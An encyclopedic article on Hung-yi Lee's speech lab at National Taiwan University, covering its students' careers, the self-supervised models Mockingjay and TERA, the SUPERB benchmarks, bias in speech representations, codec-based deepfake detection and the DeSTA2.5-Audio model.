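# Hung-yi Lee's Speech Processing and Machine Learning Lab at National Taiwan University, and its students

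## The lab, its members and their later careers

Hung-yi Lee, a professor of electrical engineering and of computer science, runs the Speech Processing and Machine Learning Lab at National Taiwan University (NTU) in Taipei. The lab's members work on getting computers to recognise speech, produce it and converse in it, and since about 2020 they have also studied text-only language models. Two of its students started S3PRL, a free software toolkit for models that learn from speech without transcripts. Students from the lab also helped build SUPERB, a set of tests for comparing such models.

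### Hung-yi Lee and the problem of labels

Lee earned a master's degree in 2010 and a doctorate in 2012 from National Taiwan University, where he now teaches, according to the university's short official biography, *Hung-yi Lee*. He then spent a year as a postdoctoral fellow at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy. From September 2013 to July 2014, he was a visiting scientist in the Spoken Language Systems Group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). At least two of his students later earned doctorates in that group.

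Lee was still an associate professor in the summer of 2022. By 2026 he was a full professor, according to *Principal Investigator*, the staff list of National Taiwan University's AI research centre. He was also a fellow and board member of the International Speech Communication Association, and his YouTube channel on deep learning had more than 350,000 subscribers.

The centre's principal investigator is Lin-shan Lee, now an emeritus professor, whom the university credits with the first comprehensive framework for recognising Mandarin speech. Much of the lab's history involves his partnership with Hung-yi Lee. They supervised students and published together, including a 2018 paper with the student Sung-Feng Huang on encoding spoken words by sound and meaning for searching recordings. Hung-yi Lee's official biography still lists older interests of this kind, namely searching speech, answering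 questions about it, and chatbots with a controllable style. It also lists "unsupervised" speech recognition, which means learning to transcribe without matched pairs of recordings and transcripts. This interest is the closest to what became the lab's main line of research.

The lab's stated aim is to cut the amount of annotated data that a machine needs. National Taiwan University's *Prof. Hung-yi LEE*, which presents the lab to possible research partners, points out that human annotation is slow and expensive, that speech technology covers many tasks besides transcription, and that people speak more than 7,000 languages. Covering just the five tasks it names (recognition, synthesis, voice conversion, noise removal and question answering) in every language would take some 35,000 separate annotated collections, which nobody will ever make. The argument is sound for annotation, but a language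 with hardly any recordings remains hard to serve however well a model learns.

### Some terms

*Labelled data* are examples with the right answer attached. For speech recognition, the label is a transcript; for other tasks, it might be the speaker's name or the emotion in the voice. A person usually has to supply the label.

*Self-supervised learning* gets round this by taking the answers from the recording itself. A program hides or alters part of the recording, and the model has to predict the missing or original part from what remains. Since the program has the original, it can score every prediction without a human, and the model learns regularities of speech over many hours of sound. A small amount of labelled data is then enough to adapt it to a particular task. Accounts of the method often compare it to the way children acquire language, though the comparison is loose because children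 also have people who respond to them.

The model carries over its *representation* of speech from one task to the next. This is the list of numbers it uses to encode a piece of sound, often several hundred for each brief slice. If training has gone well, slices that are alike in ways that matter get similar lists, and a small additional network can identify the words or the speaker from them. A *pretrained speech model* is one that has already been trained on unlabelled speech in this way and is ready for reuse.

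A *token* is the unit that a language model reads and predicts. In text it is a word or a piece of one; in speech it can be a code for a short stretch of sound. The language model itself is a rule for assigning probabilities to sequences of tokens. Chuang (2026), in *Towards Factual and Trustworthy Large Language Models*, an MIT doctoral thesis by Yung-Sung Chuang, who worked with Lee as an undergraduate, gives the standard formula for a sequence $x$ of $T$ tokens:

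$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$. The probability of a three-token sentence is the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the probability of real text as high as possible. This is also self-supervised learning, where the hidden part is always the next token. To generate text, the model chooses a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. A *large language model* (LLM) is a language model with a very large number of parameters, commonly billions.

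That formula does not refer to truth, which is one way to see why models *hallucinate*, or produce fluent output that contradicts the facts or the material they were given. Chuang separates two cases. In a parametric hallucination, the model fails to store or retrieve a fact about the world, as when it places the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. In a contextual hallucination, the model has the right information in its input but fails to use it, as when it contradicts a document it is summarising. The distinction matters in practice because a reader can catch the contextual error by comparing the summary with the document, but needs outside knowledge to catch the parametric one.

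For transcription the usual yardstick is the *word error rate*. It compares a machine's transcript with a correct one and counts the wrong words ($S$, for substitutions), the missing words ($D$, deletions) and the added words ($I$, insertions), then divides by the number of words actually spoken ($N$):

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

If a speaker says ten words and the transcript has one wrong, one missing and one extra, the word error rate is 30%. Lower is better. The rate can exceed 100% because a bad system can add any number of extra words. It also counts all words equally, so a missing "not" raises it no more than a missing "the".

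### How the students trained

Many of the lab's students worked with two professors, Hung-yi Lee and Lin-shan Lee. Shu-wen Yang and Huang name both as their advisers, and Andy T. Liu, who founded S3PRL with Yang, does the same in an account of the doctoral years. Haibin Wu, who specialised in fake speech, also describes working with both. Formal records can differ from these accounts. Wu's doctoral thesis on protecting voice-based identity checks from fake speech (Wu, 2023) lists Hung-yi Lee as the only adviser and Lin-shan Lee as a member of the examining committee. (The university's repository gives 2023 as the year of issue, but Wu submitted the thesis in September 2024.) Cheng-Han Chiang, whose research began with text models, names only Hung-yi Lee as an adviser.

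Students in the lab also helped teach. Liu assisted in machine learning courses from 2018, and in June 2020 lectured on self-supervised speech models in the NTU course Deep Learning for Human Language Processing. A month earlier, Liu had presented Mockingjay, the lab's own model of this type, at a major speech conference. Huang assisted in Machine Learning, Linear Algebra and Digital Speech Processing. Chiang recorded lecture videos for Machine Learning, and later used a course with more than 1,000 students to study how well a language model marks assignments.

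Students also spent time at companies, Wu most often. Wu was at Tencent in 2021, Meta in 2022 and 2023, Amazon between the two Meta stays, and Microsoft for two consecutive internships in 2024. Wu also had visiting periods at Tsinghua University and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Liu spent the summer of 2021 with Amazon's transcription service team, working on finding names in text with few labelled examples, and held a place in a doctoral programme of the Taiwanese computer maker ASUS from 2020 to 2024. Huang went to HTC, Apple and NVIDIA. These stays often led to jobs. Huang joined the NVIDIA team where he had interned, and Wu has since worked for both Microsoft and Meta.

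The lab's largest joint project outside Taipei was the 2022 Frederick Jelinek Memorial Summer Workshop (JSALT). Johns Hopkins University started the series in 1995, and it has produced several of the field's standard tools, including the speech recognition toolkit Kaldi and the translation toolkit Moses. National Taiwan University's *2022 Eighth Frederick Jelinek Memorial Summer Workshop*, which draws on an interview with Lee, describes the selection process. Researchers submit a one-page proposal the October before the workshop. A committee of 34 people then meets for three days, hears each proposal three times, sends it back for revision twice and votes on which three go ahead.

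By late 2021 an outside committee had selected Lee's proposal, "Leveraging Pre-Training Models for Speech Processing", as one of the three for 2022. The proposal was to reuse self-supervised models, the lab's central idea. The other two proposals dealt with speech translation for languages with few resources and with recognising speech that mixes languages. Twenty of the 34 committee members came from industry, 12 from universities and two from the US government. From June to August 2022 Lee led a team with members from NTU and at least ten other institutions, including Edinburgh, Carnegie Mellon, Johns Hopkins, MIT and the National University of Singapore. The university reports notable breakthroughs but does not name them.

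### Where the students went

Personal pages go out of date quickly in this field, so the positions below include dates. Wu's page still lists a post as senior applied scientist at Microsoft, but Wu, Do and colleagues give their affiliation as Meta in *T-Mimi* (January 2026).

| Name | Role in the lab | Main work | Latest confirmed position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andy T. Liu | Doctoral student, September 2018 to January 2024 | Mockingjay and TERA (self-supervised speech models); S3PRL | Researcher in the ASUS doctoral programme, to April 2024 |
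| Shu-wen Yang | Doctoral candidate; co-founded S3PRL in 2019 | S3PRL; SUPERB | Final-year candidate at NTU, seeking a research post, about mid-2025 |
| Cheng-Han Chiang | Doctoral student; first paper with Lee in 2020 | LLMs as judges of text and speech | Defended the thesis on 27 October 2025; seeking work from 2026 |
| Haibin Wu | Doctoral student; thesis submitted September 2024 | Detection of fake speech, including CodecFake | Meta, January 2026 |
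| Yung-Sung Chuang | Undergraduate, degree in 2020 | Co-author of SUPERB; later DoLa, at MIT and Microsoft | MIT doctorate, February 2026 |

Wu's 2026 paper is Meta's work, not the lab's. It concerns Mimi, a neural audio codec (a network that compresses sound into tokens and rebuilds sound from them). Rebuilding took 42.1 milliseconds for every 80 milliseconds of sound on a Samsung Galaxy S22 phone, which left little time for the other steps of producing speech. Wu and colleagues replaced the slow layers with transformer layers, the type that language models use, and cut the time to 4.4 milliseconds. Listeners who compared 200 pairs of clips heard no significant difference between the old and new designs. The clips came from full-precision versions, while the phone ran a compressed one, but compression lowered an automatic quality score only slightly, from 3.21 to 3.16. The design follows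 a codec that Wu published in 2024. Co-author Gene-Ping Yang had written a 2020 paper with Huang and Lee on separating overlapping voices.

Yung-Sung Chuang arrived at MIT in 2021, according to his page at CSAIL, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory. During his earlier degree at NTU, he worked with professors Hung-yi Lee, Lin-shan Lee and Yun-Nung Chen. James Glass, whose group Hung-yi Lee had visited in 2013, supervised his doctorate. Chuang developed DoLa, a way of reducing hallucination while a model writes, during his MIT years and an internship at Microsoft. The other three projects in his thesis also date from after he left Taipei. In the acknowledgments, he tells Hung-yi Lee, Chen and Lin-shan Lee, "I could not have gotten into MIT without your guidance and encouragement". Acknowledgments are often generous, but this one is unusually specific. Chuang also collaborated with Hung-yi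 Lee after the move, and in 2023 they published a paper with Chiang and Glass on testing sentence representations.

Wei Fang also worked with both Lees as an NTU undergraduate, then took a master's degree and a doctorate in Glass's group. According to an undated biography at MIT CSAIL, he was about to join the company Subconscious to build LLM agents, programs that use outside tools to carry out tasks.

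Other students stayed in Taipei for their doctorates. Sung-Feng Huang, who had worked on imitating a new speaker's voice from a few samples, became a research scientist at NVIDIA Research Taiwan in March 2025. NVIDIA's page *Sung-Feng Huang* confirms the post. Guan-Ting Lin, a co-author of SUPERB, had completed a doctorate under Lee by May 2026, according to an author note in *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026), and now works on spoken dialogue.

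Chung-Ming Chien left after a master's degree with both Lees and in September 2026 was a fifth-year doctoral student under Karen Livescu at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC). In April 2025 Chien co-led a long survey of spoken language models, which take speech as input and answer in text or speech. Livescu, Wu and Hung-yi Lee were among the co-authors. That summer Chien went to Kyutai in Paris to work on Moshi, a voice model that can listen and talk at the same time. MoshiRAG, which adds the ability to look up information during the conversation, followed in April 2026.

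## Learning speech from unlabelled recordings, and comparing the results

Mockingjay, the model Liu presented in May 2020, learns by repairing damaged recordings. Its successor, TERA, does the same with more kinds of damage. The lab's larger contribution was a shared benchmark for comparing such models, which its students built afterwards. Mockingjay and TERA both did poorly on it.

### Mockingjay: rebuilding hidden sound

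*Mockingjay* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) adapted BERT, a text model that learns by filling in blanked-out words, to speech. Speech is continuous and has no ready-made words to blank out, so a program cuts the recording into short frames, one every 10 milliseconds, and measures each frame's energy in each frequency band. These measurements, called Mel features, are the model's input.

The program then selects 15% of the frames. In 80% of cases it sets them to zero, in 10% it replaces them with random frames, and in the other 10% it leaves them unchanged, because the model will receive unaltered speech in use. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a model could fill a one-frame gap by copying the frame next to it. To prevent this, the program blanks seven frames in a row for the smaller of Mockingjay's two versions.

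A transformer reads the damaged recording and computes a representation for each frame from the frames on both sides of it. (Most earlier speech models used only the past.) A small network turns these representations back into frames. Training reduces the absolute difference between the rebuilt frames $\hat{x}_t$ and the originals $x_t$, over the set $M$ of selected frames:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t \in M} \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert_1$$

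Afterwards the researcher discards the small network and keeps the transformer. The smaller version of the transformer has three layers and 21.4 million parameters. It learned from 360 hours of LibriSpeech, a public collection of English audiobooks, on a single consumer graphics card.

Liu and colleagues tested Mockingjay with few labels on recognising phonemes, the smallest units of sound that tell one word from another. A linear classifier, a very simple network, had to assign each frame to one of 72 phonemes. Using Mel features and all 360 hours of labelled speech, it was right 49.1% of the time. Mockingjay reached 57.9% with 0.36 labelled hours, about 22 minutes, after brief fine-tuning, which means further training of the whole model on the labelled task. The comparison somewhat favours Mockingjay, because fine-tuning could adjust a 21-million-parameter transformer, while only a linear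 classifier was trained on the Mel features. But Liu and colleagues also found the same transformer hard to train from scratch, even with labels.

### TERA: more kinds of damage

*TERA* (Liu, Li and Lee, 2020; journal version 2021) kept Mockingjay's masking in time and added two alterations. Frequency alteration blanks a band of up to 16 of the 80 frequency rows throughout the recording, and magnitude alteration adds random noise to the values. Without these additions, TERA is the same as Mockingjay.

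Liu and colleagues trained a model on each of the seven possible combinations of time, frequency and magnitude alteration. Models trained without time alteration did badly on phonemes. Frequency alteration alone was enough for strong speaker recognition. It also improved phoneme accuracy, which surprised them because a good phoneme recogniser should not depend on who is speaking. These tests used 100 hours of speech, and magnitude alteration helped in most of them, but it made little difference with 960 hours. Averaged over nine tests, accuracy was 79.48% for Mockingjay, 83.58% with frequency alteration added, and 83.61% with all three alterations.

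When Liu and colleagues added 500 hours of noisier speech to the pretraining set, TERA improved but Mockingjay got worse. They suggest that a model trained to reconstruct every detail also stores the noise.

The paper also includes a control, the same network without pretraining. The comparison shows that pretraining helped much more when labelled speech was scarce. With 100 hours of labelled speech, the network scored 88.7% on phonemes without pretraining and 90.4% with it. On TIMIT, which has far less labelled speech, the scores were 70.1% and 79.5%. In keyword spotting, the network without pretraining did no better than chance.

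### S3PRL and the SUPERB protocol

Liu and colleagues released TERA in S3PRL, the lab's toolkit. Researchers can use the toolkit to load a published speech model, extract its representations, and apply them to a ready-made task with data preparation and scoring included. They can also run a new model on the same tasks. This was valuable because groups had been testing their models in incompatible ways. One would fine-tune a whole model for transcription and another would train a linear classifier on phonemes, so nobody could tell which model was better.

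With colleagues at MIT, Facebook, Johns Hopkins, Amazon and Carnegie Mellon, the lab turned the toolkit into a standard test. Yang, Chi and colleagues (2021), in *SUPERB*, set out the protocol. The tester freezes the pretrained model, so that its parameters cannot change, and collects the output of every layer. For each task, training finds one weight per layer and combines the layers:

$$h_t = \sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l \, h_t^{\,l}, \qquad \sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l = 1, \quad w_l \ge 0$$

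Here $h_t^{\,l}$ is the representation of moment $t$ in layer $l$. A small network, the same for every model, takes $h_t$ and does the task. For five of the original ten tasks, this network is only a linear layer. Transcription uses a two-layer recurrent network, and searching for a spoken phrase compares representations directly, without a trained network. *SUPERB-SG* (2022) added five harder tasks.

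| Aspect | Ten tasks of 2021 | Five tasks of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Recognise phonemes; transcribe words; spot keywords; find a spoken phrase in recordings | Transcribe Spanish, Mandarin, Arabic and spontaneous English |
| Speaker | Identify a known speaker; check whether two clips share a speaker; mark who speaks when | |
| Meaning | Classify what a command asks for; extract details such as a destination | Translate English speech into German text |
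| Emotion | Classify the emotion in a voice | |
| Generation | | Convert one voice into another; separate overlapping voices; remove noise |

Combining the layers changed results a good deal. Facebook's wav2vec 2.0 had done much worse than TERA in the TERA paper's comparison, which used only each model's last layer. Later tests in the SUPERB series partly explain why. Using last layers alone, TERA identified speakers with 58.7% accuracy and the base version of wav2vec 2.0 with 45.6%. With the weighted sum, TERA scored 57.6% and wav2vec 2.0 scored 75.2%, because the sum included the speaker information in wav2vec 2.0's middle layers.

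The first SUPERB results were hard on the lab's own models:

| Input to the small network | Phoneme error | Word error rate | Emotion accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain acoustic features | 82.0% | 23.2% | 35.4% |
| Mockingjay | 70.2% | 22.8% | 50.3% |
| TERA | 49.2% | 18.2% | 56.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 5.7% | 6.4% | 63.4% |
| HuBERT Base | 5.4% | 6.4% | 64.9% |

Model size does not explain the gap, because the Mockingjay in this table has 85 million parameters and HuBERT Base has 95 million. The training task is a more likely reason. HuBERT, also from Facebook, sorts stretches of sound into clusters and predicts the cluster of each hidden stretch, while wav2vec 2.0 picks out the true hidden piece from among decoys. Neither has to rebuild the sound, including its noise, as Mockingjay does.

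### The 2024 evaluation

By 2024 the benchmark had grown to 33 models and all 15 tasks. Fourteen of the models came through its public submission system. In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models*, Yang, Chang and colleagues (2024) defend keeping the model frozen mainly on the grounds that it takes less computing power. Fine-tuning the large wav2vec 2.0 takes four to eight graphics processors, whereas every SUPERB task runs on one.

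About half the models beat plain acoustic features on every task, and most of the others failed to do so on one to three tasks. Mockingjay failed on six. WavLM Large was the strongest overall. It is a Microsoft model that extends HuBERT's method by mixing other voices and noise into the training recordings. With only small networks on top, it came close to or beat the best conventional systems on eight tasks, including transcription, speaker verification and translation. No model came near the best specialised systems at removing noise or separating voices.

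The evaluation also showed that layer weights are an unreliable guide to where a model keeps its information, although researchers often use them as one. Yang and colleagues tested layers one at a time and compared the results with the weights. The rank correlation (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation, −1 for the reverse) was 0.39 for phonemes and 0.49 for speakers. For voice conversion it was −0.69, so layers with larger weights tended to perform worse.

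Most differences between four large models were statistically significant. In marking who speaks when, however, three of the four had error rates between 5.5% and 5.8%, with no significant difference between them, while WavLM was clearly ahead at 3.2%. Yang and colleagues then repeated three tasks with much less labelled data, and again with added noise and echo. The rankings mostly stayed the same, except in phoneme recognition. There, HuBERT did better than WavLM with an hour or less of labelled speech, and WavLM overtook the leader, data2vec, when the recordings had both noise and echo.

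### Does the ranking depend on the small network?

SUPERB measures a pretrained model $\phi$ by the lowest error that a network $f$ from one fixed family $\mathcal{F}$ can reach with it:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} E(f \circ \phi)$$

A different set of small networks might favour a different model. Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Speech Self-Supervised Representation Benchmarking*, using nine models and two sets of small networks. The first set followed SUPERB, and its scores matched the public leaderboard almost perfectly on the two tasks with identical settings. The second set used other designs from the literature.

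The two rankings agreed closely for transcribing LibriSpeech, with a rank correlation of 0.97. They agreed much less on other tasks, with correlations of 0.75 for speaker verification, 0.66 for classifying commands, 0.34 for emotion and 0.15 for transcribing Basque. Zaiem and colleagues suspect that the LibriSpeech ranking is stable because nearly every model has already trained on that dataset. They also argue that testing with weak small networks favours needlessly large pretrained models. DistilHuBERT, a compressed HuBERT, had a 9.1% error rate in speaker verification with SUPERB's network and 2.85% with a stronger one. WavLM Large, which has more than 13 times as many parameters, had a slightly higher error rate of 2.98% with SUPERB's network.

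The objection is sound, but some of its numbers support it less than they appear to. A correlation across only nine models is noisy, and the second network for Basque was much worse than the first, raising the average word error rate from 45% to 69%. The top rankings also changed less than the middle ones. In the published scores without a separate language model, WavLM Large ranks in the top four of nine on every task with either set of networks.

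The 2024 checks do not resolve the objection, because they vary the data and the noise but keep the small networks fixed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results compare models only in their specific setting. They say it would be better to use several small networks per task or full fine-tuning, but call both computationally infeasible. That may be too pessimistic, since *MiniSUPERB* (2023) came close to SUPERB's ranking (a correlation of 0.954) with over 97% less computation. Savings on that scale could make it feasible to test a few extra networks.

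SUPERB planned tracks that let entrants choose their own networks, but Zaiem and colleagues report in the longer *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking* (2023) that nobody had entered them. *ML-SUPERB 2.0* (2024), a multilingual successor, reconsidered the single fixed design. A narrow lead on the English benchmark is still poor evidence that one model will beat another under a different network.

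### What else pretraining carries over

A model that learns from unlabelled speech may also pick up associations that nobody intended. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the social bias of speech self-supervised models*, a study from the lab, looked for them with an existing measure called SpEAT. It takes recordings from two groups of speakers, $X$ and $Y$, and recordings of speech with positive ($A$) and negative ($B$) emotion. For each speaker's recording $w$ it computes how much closer the representation lies to the positive speech than to the negative:

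$$s(w) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w,b)$$

The effect size $d$ is the average of $s$ over $X$ minus its average over $Y$, with the difference divided by the standard deviation of $s$ over both groups. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

Women's voices lay closer to positive speech than men's, with $d$ at 1.21 in wav2vec 2.0 Base and 1.04 in HuBERT Base. For American speakers compared with Korean ones, $d$ was 0.21 and 0.68, and for young speakers compared with old ones it was about 0.5 in both models. Plain acoustic features mostly gave values near zero or below, but one standard set reached 0.50 on gender without any training, so some of the association is in the sound itself. One small version of wav2vec 2.0 scored only 0.07.

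Bias tended to grow as pretraining went on, and larger models were not consistently worse. Of four ways to compress a model, only row pruning, which removes parts of each layer's feed-forward network, generally reduced all three biases. However, moderate row pruning raised wav2vec 2.0's phoneme error from 5.7% to 8.9%. The study used 55 to 60 recordings per group and models trained mainly on English. It measured distances between representations, so it does not show that a finished product would treat anyone differently.

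An earlier paper from the lab, *Don't speak too fast* (2021), varied the pretraining data. Models pretrained on slower speech did better overall.

### Who took it up, and the move to many languages

WavLM is the clearest example of SUPERB being used outside the lab. Its developers at Microsoft used SUPERB's layer weights to analyse what each layer contributes, an interpretation that the 2024 evaluation later warned against. DistilHuBERT's developers did the same, but the model counts as the lab's own work because Heng-Jui Chang, Yang and Lee developed it and it is in S3PRL.

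*ML-SUPERB* (2023), a joint project that Lee co-authored, extended the protocol to 143 languages. It kept the frozen model and the weighted sum but trained its small networks in ESPnet, another open speech toolkit. A challenge that year brought the total to 154 languages, and *Findings of the 2023 ML-SUPERB Challenge* (2023) concluded that making models bigger was not the only workable approach.

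*The ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2025) dropped most of the original rules. Entrants could use almost any data and any model that fitted on the organisers' server, which kept the test recordings hidden. Systems had to identify the language and transcribe the speech in 149 languages and in 93 accents and dialects. The measure was character error rate, which works like word error rate but counts characters. WavLM, trained only on English, was the worst baseline. The best self-supervised baseline, XEUS, had an error rate of 40.2% on the general test and 68.7% on accents and dialects. OpenAI's Whisper, which learned from transcribed speech, had an error rate of 44.3% on accents and dialects.

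Three teams submitted five systems, all of which ranked above the self-supervised baselines. The lowest error rate on accents and dialects was 30.2 points below that of XEUS. Tallinn University of Technology had the highest combined score. Its system identifies the language, then passes the recording to the recogniser that suits that language best (*TalTech Systems for the Interspeech 2025 ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge*, 2025). Most of those recognisers already existed. This is a sensible way to transcribe 149 languages, but it doesn't measure how much one frozen model has learned.

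The SUPERB name has also spread to Dynamic-SUPERB, for models that follow spoken instructions, and Codec-SUPERB, for audio compression.

### What researchers use in 2026

Newer models have replaced Mockingjay and TERA. *OLIVE* (2026) compares its new speech model with wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and two versions of data2vec, but with neither of the lab's models. It still runs the whole comparison through the lab's S3PRL toolkit, using the default settings to save computing time. Those settings can understate a model's accuracy. In the 2024 evaluation, HuBERT Base identified speakers with 67.4% accuracy at the default learning rate and 81.4% at the best one.

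The leading pretrained models are old by the standards of the field. *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* (2026) describes wav2vec 2.0, from 2020, as the most widely used and WavLM as by far the best open model on SUPERB. Newer models are starting to beat WavLM on some measures. SpidR 2.0, which *GSLM2* (2026) tested in November, has a lower phoneme error than WavLM at the larger size (2.72% against 3.06%), though WavLM still does better on most of the tasks where the two can be compared directly.

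Developers of applied systems sometimes train the model further instead of leaving it frozen. *The Voice on the Line* (2026) describes a system for phone calls and meetings in which WavLM did not help when the developers used only its outputs. When they trained it as part of the system, the main error measure fell from 11.44% to 10.55%. Newer encoders that had learned from around fifty times as much speech helped less or not at all.

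Some recent language models that accept sound have no separate speech encoder. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) tested the early layers of two such models on SUPERB and found them competitive with HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0.

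## Models that converse by voice, and detectors of synthetic speech

The pretrained models in SUPERB turn speech into lists of continuous numbers. To produce speech, however, a language model needs sound represented as tokens from a fixed set, which neural audio codecs provide. Engineers first built these networks to compress audio files, and language models now use them to produce speech, including imitations of a particular person's voice. The lab's students have worked on detecting such imitations, and on voice models that process more than the words spoken and can reason during a conversation.

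### How a codec turns sound into tokens

A codec has three parts. An encoder turns each short slice of sound into a list of numbers, $z$. A quantiser finds the closest entry in a learned table, or codebook, and keeps only the entry's index, which is the token. A decoder then turns the entries back into sound. One table is too coarse for good sound, so many codecs use several in a row, and each encodes the error that the previous one left:

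$$r_0 = z, \qquad q_k = \text{the entry of table } k \text{ nearest to } r_{k-1}, \qquad r_k = r_{k-1} - q_k$$

The decoder receives the sum of the chosen entries $q_k$, which is close to $z$. SpeechTokenizer, for example, cuts speech into 50 slices a second and uses eight tables of 1,024 entries. Each token takes 10 bits, so a second of speech takes 50 × 8 × 10 = 4,000 bits, compared with 256,000 for the same speech uncompressed. Its developers also trained the first table to match HuBERT's clusters, so that the first token of each slice carries mostly the words and the others carry more of the voice.

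To imitate someone's voice, a program gives a language model the text to speak and the tokens of a sample recording, which can be as short as three seconds. The model continues the sequence as it would continue a text, and the most likely continuation is in the same voice. The decoder turns the new tokens into sound.

Codecs differ in how much information they lose when they compress and rebuild speech. The lab's Codec-SUPERB (2024) compares them partly by running existing speech models on the rebuilt sound and measuring how much worse the models perform than on the original.

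### CodecFake: training detectors on rebuilt speech

Since 2015 the ASVspoof challenges have given researchers shared collections of fake speech for training detectors. The fakes in the widely used 2019 collection were made with older synthesis methods. In *CodecFake*, Wu, Tseng and Lee (2024) tested whether detectors trained on those fakes could catch speech made with codecs.

Wu and colleagues built their dataset by running recordings of 107 speakers through 15 codecs from six families and labelling the rebuilt copies as fake. The dataset contains no speech from a language model. Speech generators have very different language models, but they all end with a codec's decoder, so a detector that learns to recognise the decoder's traces ought to work on many of them. This approach was also practical because Microsoft had withheld two of the generators, VALL-E X and SpeechX, over the risk of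 misuse, and Wu and colleagues had to collect test clips from the demonstration pages.

Researchers usually measure a detector by its equal error rate. The detector gives each recording a score, and its user sets the threshold for accepting a recording as genuine. A lenient threshold lets more fakes through, while a strict one rejects more genuine speech. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes accepted equals the share of genuine recordings rejected, so 0% is perfect and 50% is no better than guessing.

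Detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 usually had error rates above 30% on the rebuilt copies. The table shows how detectors did on speech from actual generators. For all training on codec copies, Wu and colleagues used AASIST-L, a smaller version of the detector AASIST.

| Training data | VALL-E (755 clips) | VALL-E X (36 clips) | SpeechX (12 clips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019, AASIST | 9.9% | 36.1% | 33.3% |
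| ASVspoof 2019, AASIST-L | 13.9% | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| Copies from Encodec | 0.4% | 5.6% | 8.3% |
| Copies from SpeechTokenizer | 0.5% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Copies from one AcademiCodec model | 58.9% | 50.0% | 58.3% |

The paper's headline result, an error of 0.4%, depends heavily on the choice of codec. For nine of the 15 codecs, the detector was worse at spotting VALL-E's speech than one trained on the old dataset. Encodec probably gave the best result because VALL-E generates Encodec's tokens, so the detector had trained on speech from the decoder VALL-E uses. The VALL-E clips also imitate two speakers from the collection of recordings that supplied the training data, though neither speaker was in the training data. Error was higher on clips from other sources, and the SpeechX figures rest on so few clips that an error of 8.3% means one clip in twelve.

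A more basic objection is that a codec's traces do not prove that speech is fake, because genuine speech carries the same traces when a phone compresses a call with a neural codec. According to *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), detectors trained on rebuilt speech learn to associate these traces with fakes, which makes them more likely to reject genuine compressed speech. The problem varies a lot between codecs. On the ASVspoof 2019 recordings, a baseline detector's error rose from 0.34% to 0.75% after processing with the codec DAC, and to 21.10% after WavTokenizer. As neural codecs spread to ordinary calls, detectors will also need other evidence.

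### Tracing a fake to its source

An investigator may also want to know which system made a fake. In *Codec-Based Deepfake Source Tracing via Neural Audio Codec Taxonomy* (2025), Chen, Lin and colleagues, including Haibin Wu and Hung-yi Lee, approached this by classifying the design of the codec used to make the recording.

Codec copies are again the easiest training data to make, but Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalized Source Tracing for Codec-Based Deepfake Speech*, found that tracing models trained only on copies overfit to the parts of a recording without speech. These models did well on other copies but badly on speech generated by a language model. One plausible reason is that a codec's faint noise is easiest to detect in silence. Copies also keep the pauses of the original recording, so a model trained only on them never encounters the artificial pauses in generated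 speech.

Pauses can be good evidence of whether a recording is genuine when a detector's training data include actual fakes. *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026) measured which parts of a recording influenced a detector's decisions. Stretches without speech accounted for about 25% of the evidence that a recording was genuine with one speech generator and 7% with another, although the detector's error rates were similar (5.5% and 6.5%).

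Chen and colleagues propose a remedy, SASTNet, that makes it harder to rely on silence. It combines features from OpenAI's transcription model Whisper, which mostly reflect what the speaker says, with acoustic features from wav2vec 2.0 and AudioMAE, a general audio model. They tested it on *CodecFake+* (2025), a larger successor to CodecFake that includes generated speech. SASTNet did better than earlier tracing models, but its F1 scores on generated speech were still under 50%. (F1 averages the share of a system's identifications that are correct and the share of true cases that it finds, and it is low if either is low.) Such tracing could give an investigator a lead, but it is much too unreliable to serve as proof.

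### DeSTA2.5-Audio: a model that writes its own training answers

A common way to build a model that understands audio is to attach a speech encoder to a text language model and train the combination on recordings paired with questions and answers. The combined model can often identify sounds but is worse at things the text model did well, such as following an instruction to answer in a certain format. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

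Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the loss to the training answers. Human annotators or another language model usually write these, so the model being trained has to learn their phrasing along with the content of the recording. In *DeSTA2.5-Audio*, a joint project with NVIDIA, the language model writes its own training answers.

First, a program turns the labels that come with a recording into a text description, which might give the words "If not me, then who?" and add that the speaker is female, sad and very quiet. The language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, reads the description $x^{\text{text}}$ with a randomly chosen instruction $p$, such as "Describe the audio", and writes an answer:

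$$y = \text{LLM}(x^{\text{text}}, p)$$

The recording then replaces the description, and the system learns to produce the same $y$ from it. Llama and the audio encoder, Whisper, stay frozen. Training changes only the adapter between them, which has 131 million of the system's 8.8 billion parameters. Llama would give this same answer if it read the description, so its style does not have to change. The adapter only has to make the recording affect Llama as the description did.

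To test the idea, Lu and colleagues kept the recordings, descriptions and instructions the same and changed only the model that wrote the answers. They also measured how surprising Llama found each set of answers, using perplexity:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 1 means that Llama predicted every token with certainty, and a perplexity of 2 means that on average it was as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

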